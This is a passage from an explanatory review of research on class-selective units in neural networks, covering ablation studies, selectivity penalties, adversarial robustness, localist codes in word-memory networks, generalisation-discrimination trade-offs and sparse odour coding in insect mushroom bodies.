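It is unclear why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. To find out, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the first few epochs of training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet and measured selectivity throughout. Selectivity rose sharply within the first few thousand batches of images. In the early and intermediate layers, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

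Removing the most selective units from the early and intermediate layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Even in the first epochs, removing random units from the same layers did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

To test whether the early peak was necessary, Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and intermediate layers with α = −20. Accuracy was much lower when they applied it from the start of training, but almost normal when they applied it from the sixth epoch onwards. Further tests showed that delaying the penalty until after the first epoch was enough. A weak penalty of α = −1 made little difference no matter when it began. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs lowered accuracy at every strength they tried.

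The researchers suggest that selective units are a crude shortcut at the start of training. The early and late layers had very similar activity patterns in the first epochs, which suggests that the network was close to linear and that late layers could directly use class information from early ones. As training continues, the late layers learn to combine more complex features, and the selective units in the earlier layers remain as leftovers.

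There is good evidence that selectivity peaks early and then becomes less important, but weaker evidence that successful training requires the peak. When Ranadive and colleagues switched off the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network caught up with ordinary networks by about epoch 20, whereas a network that kept the penalty throughout training never caught up. Preventing the early peak therefore did no lasting harm, although selectivity may have risen later, once the penalty was gone.

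The damage may also have had little to do with class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated selectivity separately for each batch of training images, and their batches contained 20 or more images per class on average. The ImageNet batches contained 256 images from 1,000 classes, so most of the classes in a batch would have had only one image. If Ranadive and colleagues calculated the penalty in the same way, it discouraged units from responding much more strongly to any one image than to the rest. At α = −20, that could interfere with learning almost any feature. In the first epochs, both the penalised networks and networks rewarded for selectivity predicted a few classes too often, which suggests that strong pressure in either direction disrupts early training.

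### Distorted images and adversarial attacks

In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same method to test generalisation to a shifted distribution. They trained ResNet18 and ResNet20 on ordinary images and tested them on copies with blur, noise and other distortions.

Networks trained to be less selective were more accurate on distorted images, with ResNet18's average accuracy rising by up to four percentage points. Part of this gain could reflect ResNet18's higher accuracy on clean images, so the researchers also divided each network's accuracy on distorted images by its accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, lower selectivity still helped with 12 of 15 kinds of distortion for ResNet18 and 15 of 19 for ResNet20. The ResNet20 result is especially useful because lower selectivity had not improved that network's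 accuracy on clean images.

In contrast, the more selective a network was, the less vulnerable it was to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image specifically to cause an error. Leavitt and Morcos found this with both of the attacks they used, which have full access to the network. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss depends on each pixel and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats this in many small steps.

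To explain the difference, the researchers measured how much a network's outputs change when its input changes slightly. The outputs changed more in less selective networks. This instability matters much more under attack than under random noise. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, and a random change to all of them has only about 1/111 of its size along any one direction. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction the network is most sensitive to. A network can therefore be less stable in that direction and still cope better with ordinary distortions, especially if spreading information over many units dilutes the effect of each disturbance, as Leavitt and Morcos suggest.

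Leavitt and Morcos also counted how many directions each layer needed to account for 90% of the variation in its activations. Less selective networks needed more directions in the early layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. Distorting or attacking the images also changed the activations along more directions in these networks, and attacks had a much larger effect than natural distortions. Leavitt and Morcos argue that attacks probably reach the directions that determine the network's answer. They did not vary the number of directions independently of selectivity, so the measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

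Lower selectivity thus improved one kind of robustness but reduced another. These tests covered two small networks and two simple attacks, and did not include networks trained to resist attacks.

### Transformers

All these experiments used convolutional image classifiers. Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which process text or images as a sequence of tokens. There appear to be no published replications of Leavitt and Morcos's experiment in transformers from 2025 or 2026, and no practical uses of their penalty in these models.

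*Feature contamination* (2024) applies a very similar index to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using a version whose image network is a transformer. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tracked units that respond to lines at particular angles while vision transformers were being trained. The training objective influenced this orientation selectivity more than anything else they examined. Comparing existing models would therefore not isolate the effect of selectivity, because models that differ in selectivity often also have different training objectives.

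Leavitt and Morcos's penalty would be easy to apply to a vision transformer that classifies images. It would be harder to apply to a language model, because the index requires a fixed set of classes. The possible next tokens are the obvious choice, but there are tens of thousands of them and many would be missing from any given batch.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, avoided the need for classes. They set out to reduce the number of monosemantic units, which respond to only one feature, and scored each activation z by how far it lies from the unit's past average z̄:

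φ = (z − z̄)² / s²

where s² is the variance of the unit's past activations. A unit with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 that suddenly outputs 3 gets a score of 16. The reasoning is that a unit for a single feature is quiet most of the time and stands out when its feature appears.

According to a proof by Wang and colleagues, simply suppressing such activations is counterproductive because it makes the units more monosemantic. Their method instead trains the layers before each unit to produce a less extreme activation, and the layers after it to give the right answer when the unit is less active. They reported that it worked well on language, image and physics-simulation tasks, in networks including BERT, a language transformer.

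This suggests that transformers can also perform well when training discourages highly specialised units. But φ measures how unusual an activation is, whatever caused it, so a unit can score highly without responding to only one feature. Training the later layers to work without a strongly active unit also resembles dropout, which can improve accuracy even if the units do not become less selective.

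## What do selective units contribute to a trained network?

Networks can perform well with very few class-selective units if training discourages them. But ordinary training produces such units, and the resulting network may rely on them even if a differently trained network would not. Morcos and colleagues found little sign of such reliance when they removed units one at a time, but they measured the combined damage across all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also measured the damage to each class.

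### Losses on particular classes

The researchers trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed single units and tested each network on new images from the collection it was trained on. Overall accuracy barely changed, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When AlexNet was trained on Places, each removal lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

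One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. The test set had 200 images of each class, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies. Together, the two losses lower this average by only

(23 + 15) / 365 ≈ 0.10 percentage points.

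That is 46 youth hostels and 30 bedrooms out of 73,000 images. The rest of the drop came from small changes across the other 363 classes, a few of which improved slightly. Even a class that went from 100% accuracy to zero would lower the average by only 0.27 percentage points.

Other units also mattered for particular classes, as the bed unit did. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because accuracy on some classes will fall slightly by chance whichever unit the researchers remove.

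Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by comparing single units with random directions. They rotated a layer's activations at random, so that each coordinate mixed all the units, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated the activations back. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy when they removed a random direction than when they removed a single unit. Single units therefore carry more information about particular classes than random directions do, although carefully chosen directions might carry even more.

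Removing more selective units caused larger losses on the worst-hit class but less damage to overall accuracy. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, based on the unit's selectivity for every class. It picked the correct class out of 365 for 38% of the units in networks it had not been trained on. Martin found a weaker link in his own ablations, where the class that depended most on a unit was rarely the class for which the unit was most selective. The two results are compatible because the classifier was wrong about most units and could learn regular mismatches between the class a unit is most selective for and the class that depends on it most.

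Zhou and colleagues tested how many units a class depends on by repeatedly removing whichever unit reduced that class's accuracy most. On average, the class's accuracy fell by about 28 points after they removed five units and by more than 40 after they removed ten, which is only 4% of the 256 units in the layer. Removing random units had a negligible effect. The result shows that a class can depend on a few units, but it doesn't show that those units respond only to that class, because the researchers selected them for their effect on accuracy rather than their selectivity.

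### Redundant units

Single ablations can also miss units that matter. Suppose three units each add 2 points to a network's "bedroom" score for an image, giving a total of 6, and the closest rival class scores 3. Removing one unit lowers the bedroom score to 4, which is still enough for the correct answer, but removing two lowers it to 2, and the network gets the image wrong. Ablating each unit separately would suggest that none of them matters, although together they determine the answer.

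For this reason, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, preferred cumulative ablation. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, ranked the units, and removed them in order. They ranked units by mutual information and also by a version of class selectivity that treats a unit as simply on or off:

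KL selectivity = max_c Σ_t p(t | c) log₂ [p(t | c) / p(t)]

Here t is the unit's state, p(t) is how often the unit is in that state overall, and p(t | c) is how often it is in that state for images of class c. The score is high if the unit behaves very differently for one class than in general. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one class scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and one that is on for exactly five scores 1 bit.

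When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a digit network together, removing those with the least mutual information with the class did more damage than removing units at random. This agreed with the findings of Morcos and colleagues, but it was caused by a difference between layers. First-layer units individually carried little information about the class, but the second layer depended on them. The second layer's own units carried more information but were often redundant.

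Within a single layer, the relationship usually reversed, and removing the most informative or selective units did the most damage. This held for networks whose activation function replaces negative sums with zero, but was less clear for networks with a different activation function or with batch normalisation.

The last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks was highly redundant. Of its 500 units, 100 were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify.

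Units can also be informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two units and two classes. Each unit is on half the time for each class, but the two units are always in the same state for one class and in different states for the other. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, and both have a selectivity of zero, but together they identify it perfectly.

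Redundancy may also differ between classes. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed half of the first layer's feature maps from a network that recognises handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 points on one character and by only 0.4 on another. When accuracy on a class barely falls, the network may not need the removed units for that class, or it may have other units that do the same thing. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither a unit's selectivity nor the damage from removing it is enough to establish its importance.

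Training affects how much a class depends on any one unit. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a unit caused a much smaller drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class. Fewer units were interpretable, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Batch normalisation also reduced the drops in class accuracy, with little change in overall accuracy. So a network can rely heavily on a bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if the task does not require one. This fits the results of training networks to discourage selectivity.

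### Selective neurons in language networks

Two experiments on language seem to contradict each other. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) severely damaged translation networks by removing 50 neurons, about 2.5% of the total. But removing the sentiment neuron hardly affected the classification of reviews.

Dalvi and colleagues trained three networks on different parts of the same data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. They reasoned that if separate networks learn similar neurons, those neurons are probably important. Setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only half a point.

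The first ranking did not measure selectivity. The researchers made a second ranking by how useful neurons were for identifying parts of speech or categories of meaning. Removing the top neurons in the second ranking damaged translation less than removing the top ones in the first, though more than removing the bottom ones. Selectivity for a linguistic category was therefore not the best guide to a neuron's importance for translation. The two rankings overlapped, and both placed neurons that tracked a word's position in the sentence near the top. Some neurons were strikingly selective. The ten words that most activated one of them were the names of nine months and "presidential".

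On one standard set of film reviews, Donnelly and Roegiest obtained an accuracy of 91.8% with all 4,096 neurons, 91.9% without the sentiment neuron and 88.5% with the sentiment neuron alone. When they removed neurons in order of their weight in the classifier, starting with the largest, accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment neuron alone until only about 100 neurons were left.

However, they trained a new classifier without the sentiment neuron but left the neuron in the language model. Their result therefore does not show that the model ignores the neuron when it predicts text. Radford and colleagues had been able to use it to steer the text the model generated.

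Dalvi and colleagues' results show how much retraining matters. A classifier that used all the neurons of a translation network identified English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. When the researchers kept only the 10% of neurons that ranked lowest for this task, accuracy fell to 15.8%. A new classifier trained on those same neurons reached 80.6%. Ablation without retraining measures what a finished system relies on, while retraining after ablation shows what information is still available. The translation and sentiment results do not conflict, because they measure different things.

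### Do common measures overstate selectivity?

Some researchers suspect that selectivity scores overstate how selective the units in these debates are. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units they examined in the last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9.

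One unit in the preceding layer had a class selectivity of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. It was a butterfly detector by the standard that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used in 2014. But the collection contained 1,241 images of monarchs, so the top 60 included fewer than 5% of them. The unit did not respond to 72 of the monarch images, and it responded to some degree to about 120,000 images of other things.

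The class selectivity index does not show this because it compares averages. The unit's average activation for monarchs was 39.2, so an index of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else. That second average is low because the unit's activation was zero for 83% of all the images.

Gale and colleagues recommend measures that set a threshold and count the errors. Recall is the share of a class above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it. Informedness combines them:

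informedness = recall + specificity − 1.

The butterfly unit's best informedness was 0.82, which a recall of 90% and a specificity of 92% would give. Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images, so at those rates about 98% of the images above the threshold would show something else. A higher threshold would exclude most of these errors but also most of the monarchs. For every unit in the hidden layers tested, at most 8% of the images in any class produced a higher activation than all the images from other classes.

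Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that this depends partly on the definition of the term. Their strictest test is very demanding, since images of other classes outnumbered images of monarchs by 580 to 1. A network also doesn't need a perfect detector in a hidden layer, because later layers can combine weak evidence from many units. Removing a unit can therefore lower a class's accuracy by many points even if the unit responds to a feature that is merely more common in that class, which is how Gale and colleagues interpret the losses. Freiesleben similarly judges the evidence that single units represent human concepts to be very weak, because the units often respond only weakly to the concept and do not play the concept's role in the network's predictions.

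### Networks that hold several items at once

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, argues that some networks learn units dedicated to a single letter or word because they have to keep several items active at once. If each item is a pattern over the same units, the combined pattern can be ambiguous, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe. Here "superposition" means activating several patterns together, not storing more features than there are units.

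A University of Bristol announcement of this research uses the names RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY as examples. Suppose that four units encode RACHEL as 1100, MONICA as 0011, JOEY as 1010 and ROSS as 0101. Activating RACHEL and MONICA together gives 1111, as does activating JOEY and ROSS, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the pair. If each name has its own unit, each pair produces a different pattern.

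In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested this idea with a recurrent network, which can retain earlier inputs because it feeds its activations back into itself. When they trained it to hold several words at once, it learned units for individual letters and words, and more of them when it had to hold more words.

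Their next study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), also tested generalisation. Each word consisted of three letters or letter pairs, so there were 1,000 possible words. The researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units on either 30 or 300 of these words, presented singly or in lists of up to nine, then tested it on the rest.

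| Training | Words in training | Recall of new words | Units selective for a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | none |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | none |
| Lists of words | 30 | very poor | none |
| Lists of words | 300 | very good | 33 |

The network generalised with single words using distributed codes, but with lists it generalised only in the version that had learned letter units. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network trained on lists of 30 words resolved ambiguous patterns by guessing familiar words, which fails when the words are new. With 300 words, there were too many possibilities for guessing to work.

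This shows that selective units do not always hinder generalisation, but it does not contradict the older argument for distributed codes. A new word such as "kap" activates the same K unit as "kip", so their representations still overlap. The code is localist for letters and distributed for words, as in the 1981 reading model discussed earlier.

Removing a letter unit made the network fail on about 25% of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. Selectivity was a poor guide to which units mattered. Two units responded to the letter I. Removing the one with a selectivity of 0.99 had no effect, but removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing an I. The first unit might have been redundant because the second also responded to I, but removing the only unit selective for X did no harm either.

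It is unclear whether the superposition catastrophe produces selective units. In his own experiments, Martin found that a greater risk of the catastrophe did not lead to more highly selective units. Networks that process one item at a time can also learn localist units. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) showed this in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* by training small networks to sort strings of 500 binary digits into ten classes. In up to about 10% of the hidden units, the activations for one class did not overlap with those for any other.

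These units were more common when there were fewer training examples. They disappeared when the researchers added enough noise to the block of digits shared by members of a class. Martin found a similar pattern when he mixed up the images of eight of the ten classes of handwritten digits. About 4,000 of the 6,500 units were then most selective for one of the two intact classes. Selective units thus seem to develop most readily when members of a class share a distinctive feature.

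Dropout at a rate of 90% increased the average number of localist units from 18 to 74. At the more usual rates of 20% and 50%, the averages were 16 and 21, so these results conflict little with Zhou and colleagues' finding that dropout made fewer units interpretable. Localist units were much rarer when the output layer had a separate unit for each class, as it does in image classifiers. This may help explain why Gale and colleagues found none in AlexNet.

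### Rare classes

Zhou and colleagues tested their networks on equal numbers of images from each class. In ordinary use, some classes are much rarer than others, which makes overall accuracy an even worse measure of damage to individual classes. If a class appears in one image out of 10,000, misclassifying every image of it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Engineers who remove units to shrink a network could therefore destroy its ability to recognise a rare class without noticing, unless they check each class separately.

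These experiments did not vary how common a class was in training, so they do not show whether rare classes depend on fewer units than common ones. Maini and colleagues' work on mislabelled images suggests that rare classes might, because the network's answers for those images depended on about a third as many units as its answers for ordinary images.

The same problem affects tests of transformers. Much of the ablation work on large language models described earlier measured perplexity averaged over all the text. Suppose removing a neuron makes a model a thousand times less likely to predict a certain word correctly, and that the word occurs once in 100,000 tokens. If nothing else changes, a perplexity of 10 will rise only to about 10.0007.

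## Why would overlapping representations generalise better, and what do they cost?

A network sees few examples of a rare class, so its accuracy on that class depends heavily on what it has learned from similar classes. Overlapping representations allow this transfer, as in the earlier example of chimpanzees and gorillas, but they also make similar inputs harder to tell apart.

### Transfer and interference

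Suppose a network has to learn which berries are poisonous, and each kind of berry activates four units. The output is the sum of the active units' weights, which all start at zero. Training on one poisonous berry raises the weights of its four units to 0.25 each, so the output for that berry becomes 1. The output for a second berry that shares three of these units is now 0.75, although the network has never trained on it. The output for a berry that shares none of the four is still 0.

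If the second berry is also poisonous, the network has generalised correctly. If it is edible, the output for it should be 0, so training has to lower the weights of its four units by about 0.19 each. Three of those units also represent the first berry, so the output for that berry drops from 1 to 0.44. Hinton and colleagues described this kind of interference in 1986.

Training on the two berries in turn eventually gives both the right output. But the difference between their outputs then comes entirely from the two units they don't share, whose weights end up at 0.57 and −0.43. Disturbing either unit now changes the output more than it did when every weight was 0.25.

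### A formula for the trade-off

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derived exact formulas for this trade-off by comparing two tasks. In the similarity task, a network receives several items and a new item, the probe, and has to pick the item closest to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the network has to pick that one. In both, the probability of picking an item is proportional to its similarity to the probe:

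P(item i) = g(xᵢ, p) / [g(x₁, p) + … + g(xₙ, p)]

Here g(xᵢ, p) is the similarity between the network's representations of item i and the probe.

The theory assumes that similarity carries information only up to a certain distance, which Nurisso and colleagues call the resolution. A larger resolution therefore means broader overlap, not finer detail. In the simplest version, similarity is 1 within this distance and 0 beyond it. If every item is out of range, the network guesses.

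Let b be the share of all possible items that lie within range of a given item, and suppose that b is the same everywhere, as it would be for evenly spaced colours on a colour wheel. With two items, there are three possibilities in the similarity task:

- both items are within range of the probe, with probability b², and the network guesses
- only one is within range, with probability 2b(1 − b), and the network correctly picks it
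- neither is within range, with probability (1 − b)², and the network guesses

The probability of success is therefore

½b² + 2b(1 − b) + ½(1 − b)² = ½ + b − b².

In the identification task, the matching item is always within range. The other item is also within range with probability b, and the network then has to guess, so the probability of success is 1 − b/2.

With n items, the probability of correct identification is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb), which is close to 1/(nb) when n is large. The corresponding formula for similarity is

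1/n + Σₖ [(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ − (1 − b)ⁿ] / k, for k from 1 to n − 1.

The table gives the probability of success for two and five items.

| b | Similarity, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Similarity, 5 items | Identification, 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

With two items, increasing b from 0.1 to 0.5 improves similarity judgements but makes identification worse. Above 0.5, both get worse. With five items, b = 0.5 works poorly even for similarity, because several items are usually within range and the network has to guess among them. A network that handles many items at once therefore needs narrower representations. This fits with what Bowers and colleagues found, which is that networks trained on lists of words developed letter units.

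Uneven spaces make the similarity task harder. If b is 0.3 in half of the space and 0.7 in the other half, its average is still 0.5, but success with two items falls from 0.75 to 0.71, a loss equal to the variance of b.

These formulas do not directly explain why networks with less class selectivity are sometimes more accurate. In them, generalisation means judging which item is closest to a new one, not classifying new images. Also, b describes how far similarity extends between whole patterns of activity, and the selectivity of individual units does not determine b.

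### Tests in trained networks

Nurisso and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network with 10 hidden units and 50 stimuli arranged in a circle. When they trained it only to reproduce its input, identification improved but similarity judgements did not. When they trained it on the similarity task, both improved at first, then similarity judgements got worse while identification kept improving. The network also developed a limited resolution without being designed to have one, because the activation function set the negative similarities between distant stimuli to zero.

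The formulas above matched these results only roughly, because the similarity that the network learned declined gradually with distance. Formulas for a linear decline fitted better:

similarity = ½ + b − 0.81b²
identification = 1 − 0.31b

At b = 0.5, they give 0.80 and 0.85 instead of 0.75 and 0.75. The trade-off curve that Nurisso and colleagues call universal is the same only across evenly structured spaces. A different similarity function gives a different curve.

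The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species. One part of the loss rewarded identifying the species, and the other rewarded placing species with a recent common ancestor close together. Giving more weight to the second part generally improved judgements of which of two species was more closely related to a third, but made identification worse. The result depended on the distance threshold for counting two images as similar. There was a trade-off at 20, both scores improved at 30, and the weighting made little difference at 10 or below. The improvement in both scores does not contradict the theory, because a network that starts below the best possible curve can improve on both tasks, but this possibility makes the experiment a weak test.

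Further tests used small open models from 2024 and 2025. Two vision-language models, which take images and text as input, had to pick which of four shapes was closest to a red cross. They made more errors when the cross was far from all the shapes. But a cross in the middle of the picture is also almost equally far from all four, which would make the task hard for any imprecise observer.

A test with colours was more informative. The same two models saw between 4 and 12 coloured squares and had to find the one that best matched a target. They got worse at this as the number of squares increased, and the formula for n items fitted the decline once the researchers chose a suitable b for each model. The models' scores for wrong squares also levelled off beyond a certain difference in hue, as expected if their resolution is limited.

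Three language models were asked which of two people was born closer to a given year. Their answers became less reliable as that year moved further from both birth dates, even though one date remained closer by the same number of years. But when the models were given a list of people and asked who was born in a given year, accuracy declined only slowly as the list grew to 100 people. The formula allows this only if b is very small. The models may instead have matched the digits in the text, which would not require a sense of how close two years are.

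### Does the trade-off depend on limited resolution?

Without a limit on resolution, a network could do both tasks almost perfectly. Suppose similarity declines with distance d as e^(−μd), and two items are at distances 0.2 and 0.3 from the probe. The probability of picking the closer one is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1μ)), which is 0.73 when μ = 10 and 0.99995 when μ = 100. A steeper decline also improves identification, so there is no trade-off.

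At μ = 100, however, the two similarities are only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. If noise adds 0.001 to each, they become practically equal and the network performs at chance. At μ = 10 the same noise barely matters, because the similarities are 0.14 and 0.05. With noise, a gradual decline is better for judging similarity, while a steep decline remains better for identification. Real networks have noise and limited numerical precision, so some limit is plausible, but the theory does not predict how large it is.

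The trade-off also depends on the decision rule. If a network always picked the most similar item, instead of choosing in proportion to similarity, it could perform both tasks perfectly without noise, provided similarity declined gradually across the whole space. The theory also treats each item as a whole, and Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not cover representations built from parts, such as words encoded by letter units.

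### How many units should be active?

In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied model neurons that combine several sources of information through random connections. They used "generalisation" to mean responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input, and "discrimination" to mean responding differently to similar inputs. They found that the fraction of active neurons controls the balance between the two, and that the best fraction depends on the task.

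A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose that each unit adds up many random inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold makes fewer units active. Suppose also that a unit's totals have a correlation of 0.9 for two noisy versions of the same input and zero for two unrelated inputs.

| Units active for each input | Active units shared by two versions of one input | Active units shared by two unrelated inputs |
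|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 10% |
| 1% | 54% | 1% |

Reducing the proportion of active units from 50% to 10% removes most of the overlap between unrelated inputs but only a fifth of the overlap between versions of the same input. Reducing it further to 1% removes little more interference in absolute terms, but two versions of the same input then share only about half of their active units. A moderately sparse code is therefore a good compromise in this example.

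Whether overlap is useful depends on whether the inputs require the same response. If the two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 are things the network has to tell apart, such as a poisonous and an edible berry, the overlap in the middle column is harmful, and the sparsest code has the least overlap.

How dense a code should be also depends on the type of output. In the theories of the cerebellum that began with David Marr and James Albus, sparse codes are best for learning to discriminate random stimuli. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* extends these theories to tasks with continuous outputs, such as controlling smooth movements, and finds that much denser codes are best for them. This makes sense because a small change in the input to such a task usually requires only a small change in the output.

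### Smell in the insect brain

The best-studied biological example is the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that links smells to rewards and punishments. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) reviews the evidence from fruit flies. Projection neurons carry odour information to about 2,000 Kenyon cells. In one set of experiments, an odour activated on average 59% of projection neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells.

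A reward or punishment weakens the output connections of the Kenyon cells that are active when it arrives. A new odour that activates some of the same cells will then produce part of the learned response. Researchers have tested this by making the code denser, so that more Kenyon cells respond to each odour. When they removed the feedback inhibition that keeps most Kenyon cells silent, flies became worse at learning to tell similar odours apart. Giving each Kenyon cell more inputs had the same effect.

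These experiments are good evidence that overlap impairs discrimination. The evidence that overlap helps flies generalise is less direct, and comes mainly from computer models and from signs that flies treat similar odours alike. For example, one output neuron responds to new odours but not to familiar ones, and its response is intermediate when a new odour resembles a familiar one.

A code with one Kenyon cell per odour would have no overlap, but it could represent only about 2,000 odours, and a fly would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond. With 6% of the cells active, an odour activates about 120 of them, so one cell failing makes little difference.

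Selective cells do not need selective wiring. In the locust, about 800 projection neurons feed some 50,000 Kenyon cells, and each Kenyon cell receives input from about half of them. Jortner (2013), in *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, calculated how many inputs distinguish two Kenyon cells if the wiring is random. If each of N projection neurons connects to a Kenyon cell with probability c, the average number of projection neurons that connect to one of the two cells but not the other is

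2Nc(1 − c).

This reaches its maximum of 400 when c = ½, but is only 144 when c = 0.1. Kenyon cells are selective despite their many inputs because they fire only when about 100 of those inputs are active together. The calculation shows which wiring makes the cells most different from one another, but that wiring may not be the best for a locust's behaviour.

Whether an animal generalises depends on more than overlap. Parnas and colleagues describe experiments in which flies were punished during one odour but not during a similar one. The flies preferred the unpunished odour when choosing between these two, but avoided it when the alternative was an unrelated odour, as if it too had been paired with punishment. Part of the explanation seems to be that some Kenyon cells respond when an odour begins and others when it ends, so moving directly from one odour to the other gives the fly extra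 information.

### Is the trade-off fixed?

Partial overlap can allow some generalisation while keeping representations distinguishable. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analysed 929 neurons in monkeys choosing between two gambles, on the left and right of a screen. The neurons encoded the two gambles' values along partly overlapping directions. With identical directions, it would have been impossible to tell from the activity which value belonged to which side, while with directions at right angles, what the monkey learned about values on the left would not have carried over to the right. In theory, any difference in direction is enough to separate the two values, but noise causes more errors when the directions are closer. Brain regions differed in whether they favoured generalisation or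 keeping the values separate.

A network might avoid more of the trade-off by using broad overlap for general rules and narrow representations for exceptions. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a task that requires learning both a rule and its exceptions. Each input is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow the rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the numbers. The rest, which the researchers call "facts", are random. The network has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels in its training set, without being told which labels are random.

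A linear classifier, which computes just one weighted sum, cannot learn both the rule and the facts well. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels are unrelated to the rule.

Farné and colleagues compared this with kernel regression, which predicts a label from the similarity between an input and every training example. In their analysis, many different similarity functions behave like this simple one:

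K = aρ + cρ²

Here ρ measures how closely two inputs match, from 0 for unrelated inputs to 1 for identical ones. For two random lists of 1,000 numbers, ρ is typically about 0.03 in size, so ρ² is about 0.001. The first term therefore lets examples of the rule influence predictions for other inputs. The second term has almost no effect unless the input is a training example, so it gives each example a component that other inputs barely share and that can store the example's own label.

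If f is the fraction of facts, the best balance for the usual squared error is

c/a = π / (2(1 − f)²) − 1.

This ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 5.28 when half are. At the best ratio, the network recalls every fact and has the lowest error on new inputs that kernel regression with squared error can reach in this model. In one example with 10% facts, that error was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method of learning the rule. If c is too large, the network still recalls the facts but learns the rule less well. If c is too small, it needs regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to reach the lowest error, and this makes it forget some of the facts. With another common loss function, no ratio gave both perfect recall and the lowest possible error.

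Kernel regression uses a similarity function fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own representation. To test whether learning the representation helps, Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 images from CIFAR-10. Pictures of cats and dogs had correct labels, while 1,228 pictures of cars had random ones. After training, they froze each representation and fitted a new output layer with different amounts of regularisation.

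With random, untrained features, the output layer that best classified new cats and dogs failed to recall a substantial fraction of the car labels. Training a two-layer network improved both classification and recall but did not eliminate the trade-off. In a four-layer network with about the same number of weights, the output layer that best classified new cats and dogs also recalled every car label.

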